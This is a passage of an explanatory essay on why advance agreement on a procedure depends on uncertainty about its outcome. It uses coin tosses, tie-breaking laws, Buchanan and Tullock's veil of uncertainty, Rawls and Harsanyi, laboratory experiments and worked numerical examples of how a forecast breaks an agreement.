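# How predictable outcomes turn the choice of procedure into a choice of outcome

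## Procedures, outcomes and agreement in advance

A procedure is a set of steps, fixed beforehand, that turns inputs such as votes, evidence or arguments into a decision. Elections, trials, lotteries and coin tosses are all procedures. People who want opposite decisions can often agree on a procedure for reaching one, and they commonly do so before any of them can tell what it will decide. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have asked how much their agreement depends on that uncertainty. This question matters in practice when someone can forecast the result. A political party can estimate how many seats each electoral system would give it, and artificial intelligence may one day predict where a person's thinking about morality will end up.

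### A coin toss that someone can predict

Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a painting together. Neither wants to sell it, and neither has the better claim. They agree to toss a coin, and the painting will go to Ana if it lands heads and to Ben if it lands tails. Both think this is fair and intend to keep to the result.

A coin obeys ordinary mechanics, so someone who knew its exact position, speed and spin at launch could in principle calculate which side would land up. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a coin-flipping machine and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. Tosses by hand are less regular but still slightly predictable. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses by 48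 people. Heads and tails came up equally often, but the coin landed on the side that had faced up at the start in 50.8% of the tosses. Anyone who sees the starting side therefore has a slight edge, worth about 19 dollars over a thousand one-dollar bets, and the researchers advise hiding the starting side when the stakes are high.

Now suppose Ana and Ben use a flipping machine, and Ana can work out from its settings how the coin will land, without Ben knowing she can. If she sees that it will land heads, she agrees to the toss. If she sees that it will land tails, she finds a reason to prefer another method, such as asking an aunt to decide. Over many disputes, the machine would be set to heads as often as tails, but every toss Ana agreed to would come up heads. Ben thinks he has an even chance of winning these tosses, but he has no chance. If he found out what Ana can do, he could tell from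 her agreement that he was about to lose.

Next, suppose Ben can read the settings too, and both can see that the coin will land tails. Proposing the toss now amounts to proposing that Ben get the painting, so Ben will argue for the toss and Ana will object. If they swapped heads and tails, they would swap opinions too. The toss was meant to end their quarrel over the painting, but they are now continuing that quarrel by arguing about whether to toss.

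The coin and the way the machine throws it are the same as before, but what Ana and Ben know has changed, and so has what each can expect from agreeing. In *Good Reasons for Losers*, the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann distinguishes objective chance, the probability that fits the widest evidence anyone has or could have, from epistemic probability, which depends on the evidence a particular person holds. If a fair coin is tossed and covered before anyone looks, one side is already up, so the objective chance of heads is either 0 or 1. For the people around the table, who know nothing about the result, the epistemic probability is still one half. Equal epistemic probabilities are enough to keep favouritism out of a decision. Even a biased coin will do, provided that nobody knows which side it favours when they settle which face belongs to whom.

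### Outcomes, forecasts and defaults

An outcome is what a procedure decides, together with what that decision gives each person affected. The outcome of Ana and Ben's toss includes both the coin landing heads and Ana, rather than Ben, having the painting. The second part matters for forecasting because knowing that the coin will land heads is useless to Ana until she and Ben have agreed who wins on heads. Similarly, a politician gains little from knowing how an electoral system treats large parties if she cannot guess whether hers will be large.

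Advance endorsement means accepting the result of a procedure as binding or authoritative before anyone runs the procedure. A person can accept a result as binding without regarding it as authoritative, that is, as a reason to believe something. Ben treats the toss as binding if he hands over the painting when he loses, even if he does not think the coin has found the right owner. A patient who agrees to follow whatever a panel of specialists recommends probably does regard the panel's answer as authoritative.

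A forecast is public if everyone who chooses the procedure or takes part in it knows the forecast, and private if only some of them do. Ana's reading of the machine is private until Ben learns to read it. Forecasts also vary in strength. The starting side of a hand-tossed coin supports a very weak forecast, and the settings of the machine support a perfect one.

The default is what happens if the choosers fail to agree on a procedure, so they have to weigh any proposed procedure against it. Ana and Ben might end up in court, or the painting might stay in storage. Election law often specifies the default. Elections Nunavut's *What happens if there is a tie between candidates* covers municipal elections in Nunavut, in northern Canada, that are still tied after the returning officer's recount. The officer draws a winner by lot if the candidates agree, and otherwise applies for a recount by a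 Justice of the Peace. A candidate who suspects that a careful recount would find an extra vote for her has good reason to refuse even a fair draw. In Virgin, a small town in Utah, the law left a tie of 128 votes each to the town clerk. Southern Utah Independent's *Virgin Town Council election* reported that the candidates flipped a quarter instead, though the paper doubted that the flip would settle the official result.

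### Why people commit themselves beforehand

The simplest reason to use a procedure is to settle a dispute when there is no better way to settle it. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Tie votes in county elections*, a provision dating from 1970, tied candidates appear before the county clerk and a coin toss decides the winner. The toss isn't meant to identify the better candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a toss that decides which team starts a game, which is fair even though neither team had a claim of justice to go first. The American political philosopher John Rawls called this pure procedural justice, in which no result is right in itself and any result of a fairly conducted procedure is just because the procedure produced it.

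Another reason to agree on a procedure in advance is to bind the losers, who are least likely to cooperate once they know they have lost. KIVI's *Jerome County Republican precinct committee race settled by coin toss*, a local television report, describes two Idaho candidates who tied with 75 votes each. Both had the right to request a recount after the toss, but they informally agreed beforehand not to. The incumbent lost the toss and his seat. WOKV's *Jennifer Lagner wins Atlantic Beach city commission seat after coin toss* reports that officials in Duval County, Florida, faced with a tie of 3,162 votes each, settled beforehand that the toss would be best of three, how to choose who called first, and where the coin had to land to count. Such detail leaves the loser little to contest, though a loser may still wonder about the result. In WPR's *Aces high*, a Wisconsin radio report on ties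 broken by games of chance, a candidate who lost on a draw of cards calls it "a fair process" but still asks himself whether another method would have gone his way.

Spiekermann argues that equal chances are not always enough to justify a loss to the person who bears it. He imagines two fifty-year-olds competing for a good they cannot share. The allocator gives it to whichever of them drew the lower number in a university admissions lottery decades earlier. Everyone has forgotten the numbers, so each claimant has an even chance until the allocator looks them up. Yet the loser can complain that his university place shaped his whole adult life, and that he would be a very different person if he had drawn the winning number. A fresh coin toss is easier to justify to him, because it could easily have gone the other way. Spiekermann assumes that the claimants cannot consent beforehand, so his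 claim is about imposed lotteries. Still, it suggests that ignorance of the result explains why people accept a procedure better than it explains why they should accept its outcome.

People also commit to procedures to find an answer that nobody has yet, as in the coin study. Diaconis and two colleagues had predicted in 2007 that about 51% of tosses would land on the starting side, and an earlier series of 40,000 tosses had not settled the question. Before they began, Bartoš and colleagues fixed a protocol in which coins were tossed in sequences of a hundred, the starting side for the first toss of each sequence was chosen at random, every coin was caught in the hand, and every sequence was filmed. The right answer in such cases does not depend on the procedure, and a good protocol is one that is likely to find it. Rawls's example of the same structure is the criminal trial, which is meant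 to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but sometimes fails. A forecast creates a different problem here, because participants may act to fulfil it. The people tossing the coins knew the prediction, and the researchers think it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that some of them produced the predicted result on purpose.

### Reflection procedures

A reflection procedure is a specified way of thinking further about one's values, with more time, information, discussion or AI help, and its conclusions are meant to guide action. Suppose Clara has a large sum to give away and cannot decide how much the suffering of farm animals should count against the suffering of people. She will spend a year reading a fixed list of the best work on each side, talking every week with three people who disagree with one another, and having an AI system check facts and raise objections she has missed. On the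 last day she will write down her answer and divide the money accordingly. If she commits to this plan on the first day, she has endorsed the procedure in advance. Philosophers and AI researchers have drawn up far more elaborate versions, and they disagree about whether such a procedure discovers an answer or partly creates one. Forecasting the outcome of Clara's procedure means predicting which view she will hold at the end of the year, so "whom the procedure favours" has to include which view it favours. Her reading list might tilt her answer towards animals even if nobody intended it.

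### Three senses of "neutral"

Ana and Ben would both have called their toss neutral, and they could have meant any of three things by it.

A chooser is neutral by ignorance when she does not know whom the procedure favours. Ana and Ben both start out this way. The economist James Buchanan and his co-authors called this condition a veil of uncertainty when they described people choosing the rules of a whole society. Ana is no longer neutral by ignorance once she learns to read the machine. A weak forecast, such as one based on a glimpse of the starting side, reduces her ignorance only a little.

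A person choosing a procedure is neutral in her reasons if she does not choose it because of whom it favours, even if she knows whom that is. An Idaho clerk who somehow learned how the coin would land could still hold the toss simply because the statute requires one. It is much harder to say whether people with a stake in the outcome can do the same, and whether their opponents should believe that they have.

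A procedure is neutral in effect when it favours nobody, whatever the chooser knows or intends. It must give people equal objective chances, in Spiekermann's sense, rather than equal results, since even a fair coin toss leaves somebody with nothing. On the evidence of Bartoš and colleagues, a hand-tossed coin passes this test if its starting side is chosen at random and narrowly fails if it always starts heads up. The coin under the cup fails completely because it already favours one person, though nobody knows which. Any toss that somebody could forecast also fails, even if nobody has yet done so.

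Almost any combination of these kinds of neutrality is possible. A biased coin allows neutrality by ignorance if nobody knows which way it leans, but it is not neutral in effect. Spiekermann describes an allocator who can either give a good directly to one claimant, Y, or hold an even lottery between Y and another claimant, Z. She chooses the lottery because she is partial to Z. The lottery is neutral in effect between the two, and she cannot know who will win, but her reasons are not neutral. Whether the lottery favours anyone also depends on what it is compared with. It favours neither claimant over the other, but it favours Z compared with giving the good to Y, which would leave Z with no chance. Political philosophers make similar distinctions when they debate whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* separates neutrality of effects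 from neutrality of intentions and defends a further kind, neutrality of treatment.

If people can predict what a procedure will decide, does their advance endorsement still hold, and on what grounds? If AI could predict the conclusion of a reflection procedure such as Clara's, could anyone still endorse that procedure neutrally in advance, whether because they don't know the conclusion, because their reasons are neutral, or because of its effects?

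## How uncertainty about outcomes produces agreement on rules

Ana and Ben could agree to toss a coin because neither knew how it would land. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) used the same kind of ignorance to explain how a whole society might agree on a constitution, by which they meant its rules for making collective decisions. They assumed that people look after their own interests in politics, much as they do in markets, and that a constitution needs the consent of everyone it will bind. They therefore had to explain why self-interested people would consent to the same constitution.

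### Fighting over decisions, agreeing on rules

Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan's *The Reason of Rules* (1985) begins with trade. When two people swap apples for oranges without cheating each other, an economist can call the result efficient only because both agreed to it. Brennan and Buchanan see politics as a larger exchange of this kind, in which each person accepts limits on her own conduct in return for limits on everyone else's. They judge such an exchange by whether everyone would agree to it.

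Almost every proposal in everyday politics fails this test. The people who would lose from a subsidy cut know who they are, and each of them would veto it. A veto also tempts people to bargain hard. Buchanan and Tullock point out that when every vote is necessary, each voter can try to keep the whole gain from an agreement for himself, and a large group might never finish bargaining.

Brennan and Buchanan think people have a much better chance of agreeing on rules than on particular policies, and they give the example of a dairy farmer. He will fight a government proposal to cut the support price of milk, since the cut will almost certainly make him poorer. He might still back a rule that forbids the government to interfere with any price. Under that rule he would lose his milk support, but he would also stop paying, through taxes and higher prices, for other producers' support. He would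 find it hard to tell whether he would end up richer or poorer.

The farmer's overall gain or loss is hard to work out partly because the rule covers many cases, and he gains from some and loses from others. It is harder still because a rule has to last for many periods to count as a rule. A requirement to balance the budget, for example, would mean little if it held for a single year. Over thirty years the farmer may sell his herd, his children may move to the city, and the government may switch from supporting milk to taxing it.

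As rules become more general and longer-lasting, each person finds it harder to tell which option serves her interests, financial or otherwise. People who cannot tell which rule favours them have little reason to hold out for one, even though they are as self-interested as before. They also cannot hold out for a private benefit, because the chosen rule will apply to all of them.

### What an uncertain person will accept

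People who have no reason to quarrel still need a reason to choose the same rule. Buchanan and Tullock therefore describe how an uncertain person can compare rules. She doesn't know whether she will win or lose any particular vote, so she assumes that she will sometimes do each. She can then compare rules by how well she would fare under them over many decisions.

The two economists count two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions that others make against her interests. These are highest when any single member may act for the whole group, and they fall to zero under unanimity, because she can block any decision that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as the number who must agree approaches the whole group. The best rule for her minimizes the sum of the two.

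Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member of a group of 100 expects external costs of 100 − *k* and decision costs of *k*²/120 when *k* people must agree. Her total is about 99 if one person can decide and about 83 if all 100 must agree. The lowest total is 70, when 60 must agree. She will therefore propose 60, and so will everyone else who expects the same costs. They expect the same costs only because none of them knows which side of future votes she will be on. Buchanan and Tullock note that someone who expected to be dictator would anticipate no external costs. He would therefore want a different rule.

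Brennan and Buchanan apply similar reasoning to a lottery. A community picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, so the draw itself is effectively neutral. In a town of 10,000, though, each person would have one chance in 10,000 of holding this power and 9,999 of living under it. Almost everyone would reject the rule, because the possible loss under someone else's arbitrary power far outweighs the expected gain from holding it. Brennan and Buchanan argue that an uncertain chooser concentrates on options that remove or reduce the risk of disaster. She therefore favours arrangements whose results she could broadly accept from any position, and so do other people.

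The townspeople can agree to reject the dictatorship only because they know in general terms what a dictator could do, but not who the dictator will be. Someone who could not predict even the general effects of the dictatorship would have no grounds for rejecting it.

### Real uncertainty and stipulated ignorance

Rawls reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their age, sex, talents or social position. The essay *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* explains that if they simply bargained for their mutual advantage, the result would depend on the conditions in which they started. Rawls therefore stipulated that they lack the knowledge that would let them exploit those conditions.

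Buchanan's veil of uncertainty is partial and describes real people. A farmer knows that he is a farmer but cannot tell how a rule will affect him. Brennan and Buchanan count this as an advantage. Critics of Rawls ask whether people who know who they are can choose as if they did not, and the farmer has no need to pretend. But real uncertainty can disappear. Rawls's choosers are ignorant by definition, so they cannot discover anything about themselves that would upset their agreement, whereas the farmer might hire an accountant who can work out how the rule will affect him.

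The economist John Harsanyi asked which distribution of incomes a person would choose if she had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. With equal odds, a person who maximises her expected utility will pick the society with the highest average utility. Gerber, Nicklisch and Voigt (2013), in *Strategic Choices for Redistribution and the Veil of Ignorance*, point out that Harsanyi and, before him, William Vickrey used a hypothetical veil years before Rawls did, to liken a society's choice of income distribution to an individual's choice under risk. Rawls gave his choosers no odds, and he held that they would make the worst-off position as good as possible.

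The two versions can give opposite answers. In one society, three people have utilities of 10, 10 and 40. In another, all three have 15. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first because its average is 20 rather than 15, while Rawls's prefers the second because its worst-off member has 15 rather than 10. So people who are equally ignorant of their own positions can still disagree if they treat risk differently. When Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had laboratory groups choose a principle before they knew what they would earn, most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and Rawls's principle got almost no support.

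Brennan and Buchanan prefer the word "uncertainty" to "ignorance" because the design of the alternatives affects how uncertain people are. A dairy farmer knows how a proposal to cut this year's milk support would affect him. He is less sure about a five-year ban on all farm subsidies, and much less sure about a permanent ban on all price intervention. Whoever drafts the proposals can therefore make the veil of uncertainty thicker or thinner. Brennan and Buchanan hold that, in the limiting case, their veil is equivalent to Rawls's veil of ignorance.

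### How uncertain constitution-makers have been

Buchanan and Tullock thought their account of how uncertainty leads people to agree on rules had little relevance to a society with sharp divisions of class, race, religion or ethnicity, where people can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage from the start. They argued that if people can move between groups, coalitions will tend to be temporary and the account can still apply.

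Even the American constitution of 1787 may not be a case of uncertainty producing agreement. The historian Charles Beard argued in 1913 that merchants, moneylenders and other holders of financial wealth backed it because they expected to profit, while small farmers and debtors opposed it. In the 1980s Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt analysed the delegates' votes statistically and found that the delegates' own interests and ideology predicted their support at the ratification stage, while their constituents' interests were the better predictor at the drafting stage. These correlations suggest that many delegates could guess whom the document would help, though they do not show that every clause served a known interest.

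Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob (2015), in the introduction to *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?*, ask whether the text of a constitution can show how uncertain its drafters were. Their Veil of Ignorance Project is based on the idea that political power changes hands faster than wealth or learning. Drafters should therefore be most uncertain about their future political position and, if Buchanan and Tullock are right, should find it easiest to agree on provisions about political authority. They should also worry more about power over people than power over things, and be more eager to deny powers than to grant them.

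To test this, two trained students divided 16 national constitutions into "power relations", meaning statements that somebody can or cannot do something, or can or cannot make somebody else do it. The average constitution contained about 565. On average, 75% of these statements concerned authority rather than wealth or knowledge, from 62% in Switzerland to 85% in the United States. About 47% concerned power over other people, and only 4% denied someone a power. On a single score combining authority and power over people, France, the United States, Germany and Belgium were at the uncertain end and Switzerland was at the certain end. Scores were higher in more democratic countries and lower where the regime had lasted longer. Together, these two variables accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries.

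The two students coded the texts consistently, but their scores measure uncertainty only if the theory behind them is already right. Constitutions exist largely to distribute offices and authority, so a drafter who was sure of winning power would write about authority too. The researchers found that Switzerland's position failed a basic plausibility check, but they kept the measure because it was linked to democracy.

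The historical chapters in the same book, which Imbeau and Jacob summarise, bear more directly on what drafters knew. In Chad and Cameroon the presidents kept strong control of the drafting and were fairly confident of its outcome. The chapter on West Germany reports that the occupying powers intervened so often that the effects of uncertainty were hard to distinguish from those of compromise between known interests. The chapter on Greece found weak support for the idea that the drafters there were disinterested. The American chapter takes a more favourable view than Beard did, and concludes that the text reflects the general interest more than the drafters' own. *Veilonomics* (Voigt 2015), another chapter of the book, surveys the theoretical, experimental and historical work and finds that the evidence refutes the central claims about veils.

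### Testing the argument in models and laboratories

Christian Müller questions whether uncertainty helps people agree on fair rules in *The Veil of Uncertainty Unveiled* (1998) and in a German article, *Brauchen wir einen Schleier der Unkenntnis?* ("Do we need a veil of ignorance?", 1999). The German article presents a simple model in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person is tempted to cheat. In this model, uncertain players may choose a discriminatory rule instead of a fair one, or fail to agree at all, while players who know their positions always settle on the fair rule.

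Uncertainty could also prevent agreement, as a made-up case shows. Two people will get 2 each if they agree on nothing and 5 each under a fair rule. A discriminatory rule would give 9 to one of them and 1 to the other. If neither knows who would get the 9, each expects 5 on average from either rule. A person who doesn't mind risk then has no reason to prefer the fair rule, so the two may back different rules. Once they know who would get the 1, that person will refuse the discriminatory rule because he gets 2 without any agreement, which leaves only the fair rule.

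Müller asks why, if this is so, people find it so hard to agree in practice and feel that they need a veil. Part of the answer may be the default, which is what each person has without an agreement. In the made-up case, people who know their positions can still agree because a fair rule improves on the default for both of them. But suppose the person who stands to get 9 already has 6 without an agreement. He will now refuse the fair rule, the other person will still refuse the discriminatory one, and they will agree on nothing. Existing institutions often leave somebody with an advantage to defend.

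In a laboratory, researchers can control how much people know. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* reports an experiment in which participants earned tokens by answering questions, at randomly set rates of pay. Each participant proposed a share *p* of everyone's earnings to pool and divide equally, and the experimenter carried out one proposal drawn at random. A participant's payoff was (1 − *p*) times her own earnings plus *p* times the average, so the best *p* was 0 for anyone who had earned more than the average and 1 for anyone who had earned less.

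Over 85% of the participants who made their proposals before they knew anything about their earnings asked for some redistribution, usually a modest amount, and fewer than 10% asked for complete equality. Among those who had already seen where they stood, about 70% asked for either no redistribution or complete equality. Most of the top half wanted none, and most of the bottom half wanted complete equality. The paper concludes that most people wanted redistribution as insurance against bad luck. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's account of the mechanism, since uncertain participants made similar proposals out of self-interest.

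Gerber and colleagues found less convergence. Their participants chose between communities in which members kept their own incomes, shared everything equally, or shared in proportion to what each had invested. Participants knew their own productivity fully, partly or not at all when they chose, depending on the version of the experiment. Those who knew nothing chose redistribution more often than those who knew everything. But communities with and without redistribution coexisted in every version, although the researchers interpret Buchanan and Tullock as predicting that people facing uncertainty would converge on one rule.

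This is a loose test of agreement on a constitution, because participants who disagreed could join different communities, whereas citizens have to share one constitution. The researchers drew new productivities every round from a distribution everyone knew, but their explanation is that participants behaved as if their current productivity predicted the next. If that is right, people can disagree about rules because they believe they can forecast their positions, even when they cannot.

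### How uncertainty depends on the forecaster

Buchanan and Tullock list six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested person will back a rule designed to favour her own side. She must be able to predict what kinds of issues will come up and how some of them would be decided under the rule that is generally best. Some of those decisions must be worse for her than those another rule would produce, and that other rule must be available. Her gains from it on these issues must outweigh her losses on all the rest. Everyone else must also agree to the rule.

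They conceded that people often meet the first four conditions, so their case rests on the last two. They thought a person would need to be "almost omniscient" about the issues to come to be sure of an overall gain, and that the others would not consent to a rule designed to benefit her. But both safeguards depend on how well people can predict. A person can act on a good estimate of her gains and losses without being omniscient, and the need for consent protects only those who can recognise a partisan rule. Ben agreed to tosses that the machine was already set to make him lose, because he did not know that Ana could read its settings.

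People's uncertainty about how a rule will affect them depends on their information as well as on the rule. Brennan and Buchanan write as though it came from the rule, and as though people know less about a rule's effects on them the more general and permanent it is. This holds for a person whose information stays the same. But the farmer's doubts about a ban on price intervention also depend on whether he has figures for every subsidised product he buys. A neighbour with good figures may already know that she would lose, even though the ban is equally general and permanent for both of them.

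Better forecasting could remove most of the uncertainty that comes from a rule's generality but leave much of the uncertainty that comes from its permanence. The effects of a general rule on today's farmer depend on many present prices and taxes, and a forecaster with enough data and computing power might be able to calculate them. The effects of a permanent rule depend on events that have not happened yet, such as whether his children will farm.

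Buchanan and Tullock expected better prediction to help people agree. They accepted that people would at first disagree about how each rule would work, but thought analysis and discussion could settle these differences of opinion. They compared the process to players discussing the rules of a game before anyone knows which rules will help him in a particular round. This works if people can learn from the analysis what a rule does in general but not what it does to each of them. A study of the price ban detailed enough to settle an argument about average farm incomes would probably also report results separately for dairy farms, from which dairy farmers could learn how the ban would affect them.

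## How a forecast breaks the agreement

A dairy farmer may turn against a price ban after reading in a published study that it will cost him money. The ban and his interests are the same as before, but his estimate of the ban's effect on him has changed. Simple arithmetic shows how accurate that estimate must be before he changes sides.

### What a procedure is worth to one person

People can value a procedure for itself, perhaps because it gives everyone a hearing or because their community has always used it. They can also value it for the outcomes they expect from it. For one person, then,

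*V*(*P*) = *b*(*P*) + *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *V*(*P*) is the total value she puts on procedure *P*, and *b*(*P*) is the value she puts on the procedure itself. Each *v* is the value to her of one possible outcome, and the *p* beside it is the probability she gives that outcome in her forecast. The products add up to the expected value of the outcomes. If the procedure has two possible outcomes, worth 10 and 2 to her, and she thinks them equally likely, the expected value is 6.

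A sharper forecast pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Once she knows exactly what each procedure would decide, *V*(*P*) is *b*(*P*) plus the value of that one outcome. She will then rank procedures in the same order as their outcomes, unless her liking for one procedure itself outweighs the difference in outcomes. If the outcomes are her only reason for the ranking, it is an inherited preference and would flip if the outcomes were swapped.

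A forecast can change her choice of procedure without changing how much she likes each one. While she cannot tell what either would produce, their expected outcomes look about equally good, so even a mild preference for one procedure settles her choice. Once a forecast shows that she would like one outcome much better, that preference is too weak to affect it. Someone who defends a voting method as the fair one and drops it after seeing the projections may have been sincere both times.

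### Ann, Ben and the shop

Ann and Ben (a new pair, not the heirs to the painting) own a shop together. Under their current rule, Q, they take turns running it, a week each, which is worth 5 to each of them. Q is the default, because they will keep it if they agree on nothing else. Under rule P, a panel of regular customers would interview them both and appoint one as permanent manager. The shop would do better with a permanent manager, but most of the benefit would go to whoever got the job. P is worth 10 to the winner and 2 to the loser. Neither cares about the rules for their own sake, so *b* is zero.

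If they have no idea whom the panel will prefer, each expects 6 from P and 5 from Q, and both choose P.

Now a consultant who knows the panel publishes an estimate that it will pick Ann with probability *q*, and both partners believe her. P is then worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 8*q*, to Ann and 2*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 8*q*, to Ben. Taking turns is worth 5 to Ben, so he refuses P if *q* is above 0.625.

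| Chance that the panel picks Ann (*q*) | Value of P to Ann | Value of P to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Both choose P |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 | Both choose P |
| 0.625 | 7 | 5 | Ben is indifferent |
| 0.65 | 7.2 | 4.8 | Ben refuses |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 | Ben refuses |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Ben refuses |

The agreement breaks well before the outcome is certain. When *q* is 0.65, Ben still has more than a one-in-three chance of becoming manager, but he already prefers to keep taking turns. Ann would refuse if *q* fell below 0.375, so the two can agree on P only while *q* stays between 0.375 and 0.625.

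P is still the more productive rule, since the partners get 12 between them under P, whoever wins, and 10 under Q. Before the consultant published her estimate, each could expect 6. Now each gets 5, so both would have had a better expected payoff if they had agreed to P before seeing it. That doesn't mean Ben should regret reading the estimate, because if the panel was going to pick Ann, he gets 5 instead of 2. The forecast is a loss to him only compared with what he could expect before he knew whom it would favor.

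### What sets the threshold

Ben accepts P as long as *W* − *q*(*W* − *L*) is at least *D*, where *W* is the winner's value, *L* is the loser's and *D* is the value of the default. His threshold for *q* is therefore (*W* − *D*)/(*W* − *L*), which is 5/8 when *W* = 10, *L* = 2 and *D* = 5.

A worse default makes the agreement sturdier. If taking turns were worth only 4 to each partner, Ben would keep to the agreement until his chance of losing reached 0.75, and if it were worth 2, he would accept P even when he was sure to lose. If it were worth 6, even a slight forecast against him would make him refuse. A smaller gap between winning and losing also makes the agreement sturdier. If the manager got 8 and the other partner 4, which still adds up to 12, Ben's threshold with the original default would again rise to 0.75, because he would have less to lose.

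Ben might also value the panel for its own sake, say because he thinks customers deserve a voice. If giving them a voice is worth 1 to him, his threshold is (10 + 1 − 5)/8, or 0.75. If it is worth 3, no forecast can make him prefer taking turns.

So far the numbers have measured value directly. If they are instead sums of money, in thousands of dollars, a person's attitude to risk also matters. Suppose Ben's satisfaction rises with the square root of his money. This makes him risk-averse, so he prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. He will drop P at about 0.53. A somewhat more cautious Ben would refuse P even at 50-50 odds.

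The example also requires both partners to consent. If ten people owned the shop and each had a veto, one owner who learned from the forecast that the panel disliked him could block P, even if the other nine learned almost nothing about their own chances.

### Information that arrives before the contract

Economists know this kind of loss from the study of insurance. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined people whose future supply of corn depends on which of two states of the world comes about, as a harvest depends on the weather. They can trade claims to that corn beforehand, so a farmer whose land does well only in wet years can swap some of his wet-year corn for someone else's dry-year corn. Each then has corn whatever the weather.

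Suppose somebody announces next year's weather before anyone has traded. Claims to corn in any other weather become worthless, and their owners have nothing to swap. The announcement doesn't change how much corn will grow, but it adds what Hirshleifer calls distributive risk, the risk of turning out to hold the wrong claims. He concludes that risk-averse people would want nobody to make the announcement, and would even pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

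An example with two farmers, using the same numbers as the shop, shows the size of the loss. In a wet year one harvests 10 and the other 2, in a dry year the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree to pool their harvests, each is sure of 6. If they hear the forecast first, whichever of them expects 10 will refuse to pool, so before the forecast each faces an even chance of 10 or 2. If satisfaction is the square root of the harvest, this gamble is worth the same as a sure 5.24, so each would give up about 0.76 to delay the forecast until they had signed.

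The same effect occurs in the shop. Suppose the consultant knows for certain whom the panel will pick and plans to publish the name before the partners decide. The partner she doesn't name will refuse P, and both will get 5. If she waits until they have committed, each can expect 6, so each would pay up to 1 to make her wait. Unlike the farmers, who lose because they dislike risk, Ann and Ben lose even if they don't mind risk, because the refusal deprives them of the gains from having a permanent manager.

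Hirshleifer limits the result in two ways. First, if people have already traded to the position they want, later news does not cause this damage. He thinks this order of events is more realistic, since people trade and gather information all the time. Second, news can help people produce more. A farmer who knows that the year will be dry can plant a different crop, and the extra food may be worth more than the lost insurance. Similarly, if the consultant's report also contained advice that made taking turns worth more than 6 to each partner, Ann and Ben would gain by reading it before they chose.

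### When only Ann has the forecast

Now suppose the consultant is always right and privately tells Ann whom the panel will choose. Like Ana with the coin machine, Ann agrees to P only when she is going to win, and Ben suspects nothing. Half the time Ann gets 10 and Ben gets 2. The other half, they keep taking turns and get 5 each. Ann averages 7.5 and Ben averages 3.5, which is less than the 5 he would have got by refusing P every time.

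Hirshleifer worked out a similar case for a market. Each of his traders is due to receive 200 units of corn in one state of the world and 80 in the other. One trader learns privately that the 200-unit state is coming. He sells his claims to the 80 units, which only he knows are worthless, and buys more claims to corn in the 200-unit state, ending up with about 333 units. If everyone had the same information, prices would adjust at once and each trader would keep what he started with. The trader gains only what others lose, so his private information has no value to the community.

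Hirshleifer's trader is one among many, so his sales hardly move the price and nobody notices what he knows. Ben is dealing with one person and can watch what she does. If he finds out that Ann has spoken to the consultant, he can infer from her agreement that P is worth 2 to him. He refuses, and they go on taking turns. The forecast has made Ann worse off, since she could have expected 6 without it. Turning the consultant away would have been worth up to 1 to her, provided Ben could be sure that she had done so.

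Ben may refuse even if he only suspects that Ann knows the result. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that she does. Out of 100 such cases, she knows the result in 40 and agrees in the 20 of these where she will win. In the other 60, she doesn't know and always agrees. She therefore agrees in 80 cases and wins 50 of them, which is 0.625 again. If Ben's suspicion is any stronger than 40%, he will refuse, even if he still thinks she probably doesn't know.

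A weak private forecast does not break the agreement. Suppose the consultant is right only 60% of the time. If she tells Ann to expect defeat, Ann still has a 40% chance of winning, which makes P worth 5.2 to her, so she agrees. Since Ann agrees whatever she hears, Ben learns nothing from her agreement and can safely accept P. Once the consultant is right more than 62.5% of the time, Ann will refuse after bad news, so Ben can infer from her agreement that she was told to expect victory. A private forecast that Ben knows about therefore breaks the agreement at the same degree of accuracy as a public one.

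Two people with conflicting forecasts may agree more readily than two people with none. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but the public gains only $5 from learning which horse is fastest. An owner who is sure his horse will win, and expects to make $90 by betting on it, will not pay for the race alone, but several such owners may well stage it together. Similarly, if Ann's consultant gave her an 80% chance and Ben's gave him the same, each would value P at 8.4. Together they would expect 16.8 from P, which can give them only 12. Both would happily sign, and a more accurate forecast that both believed could end the deal.

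### Losing under a rule and changing the rule

Ann and Ben choose once, before the panel meets. Legislatures keep their rules for years and can reopen them, and members who see the results may not need a consultant to tell them whom the rules favour. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, the American political scientist William Riker (1980) called institutions "congealed tastes", meaning policy preferences that have hardened into rules. His argument starts from a known weakness of majority voting, that whichever policy is chosen, some majority would usually want to replace it.

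The problem can arise with only three legislators and three policies, *x*, *y* and *z*. The first legislator prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. The second prefers *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, and the third prefers *z* to *x* and *x* to *y*. Two of the three therefore prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. Whichever policy is in force, two legislators would vote to replace it.

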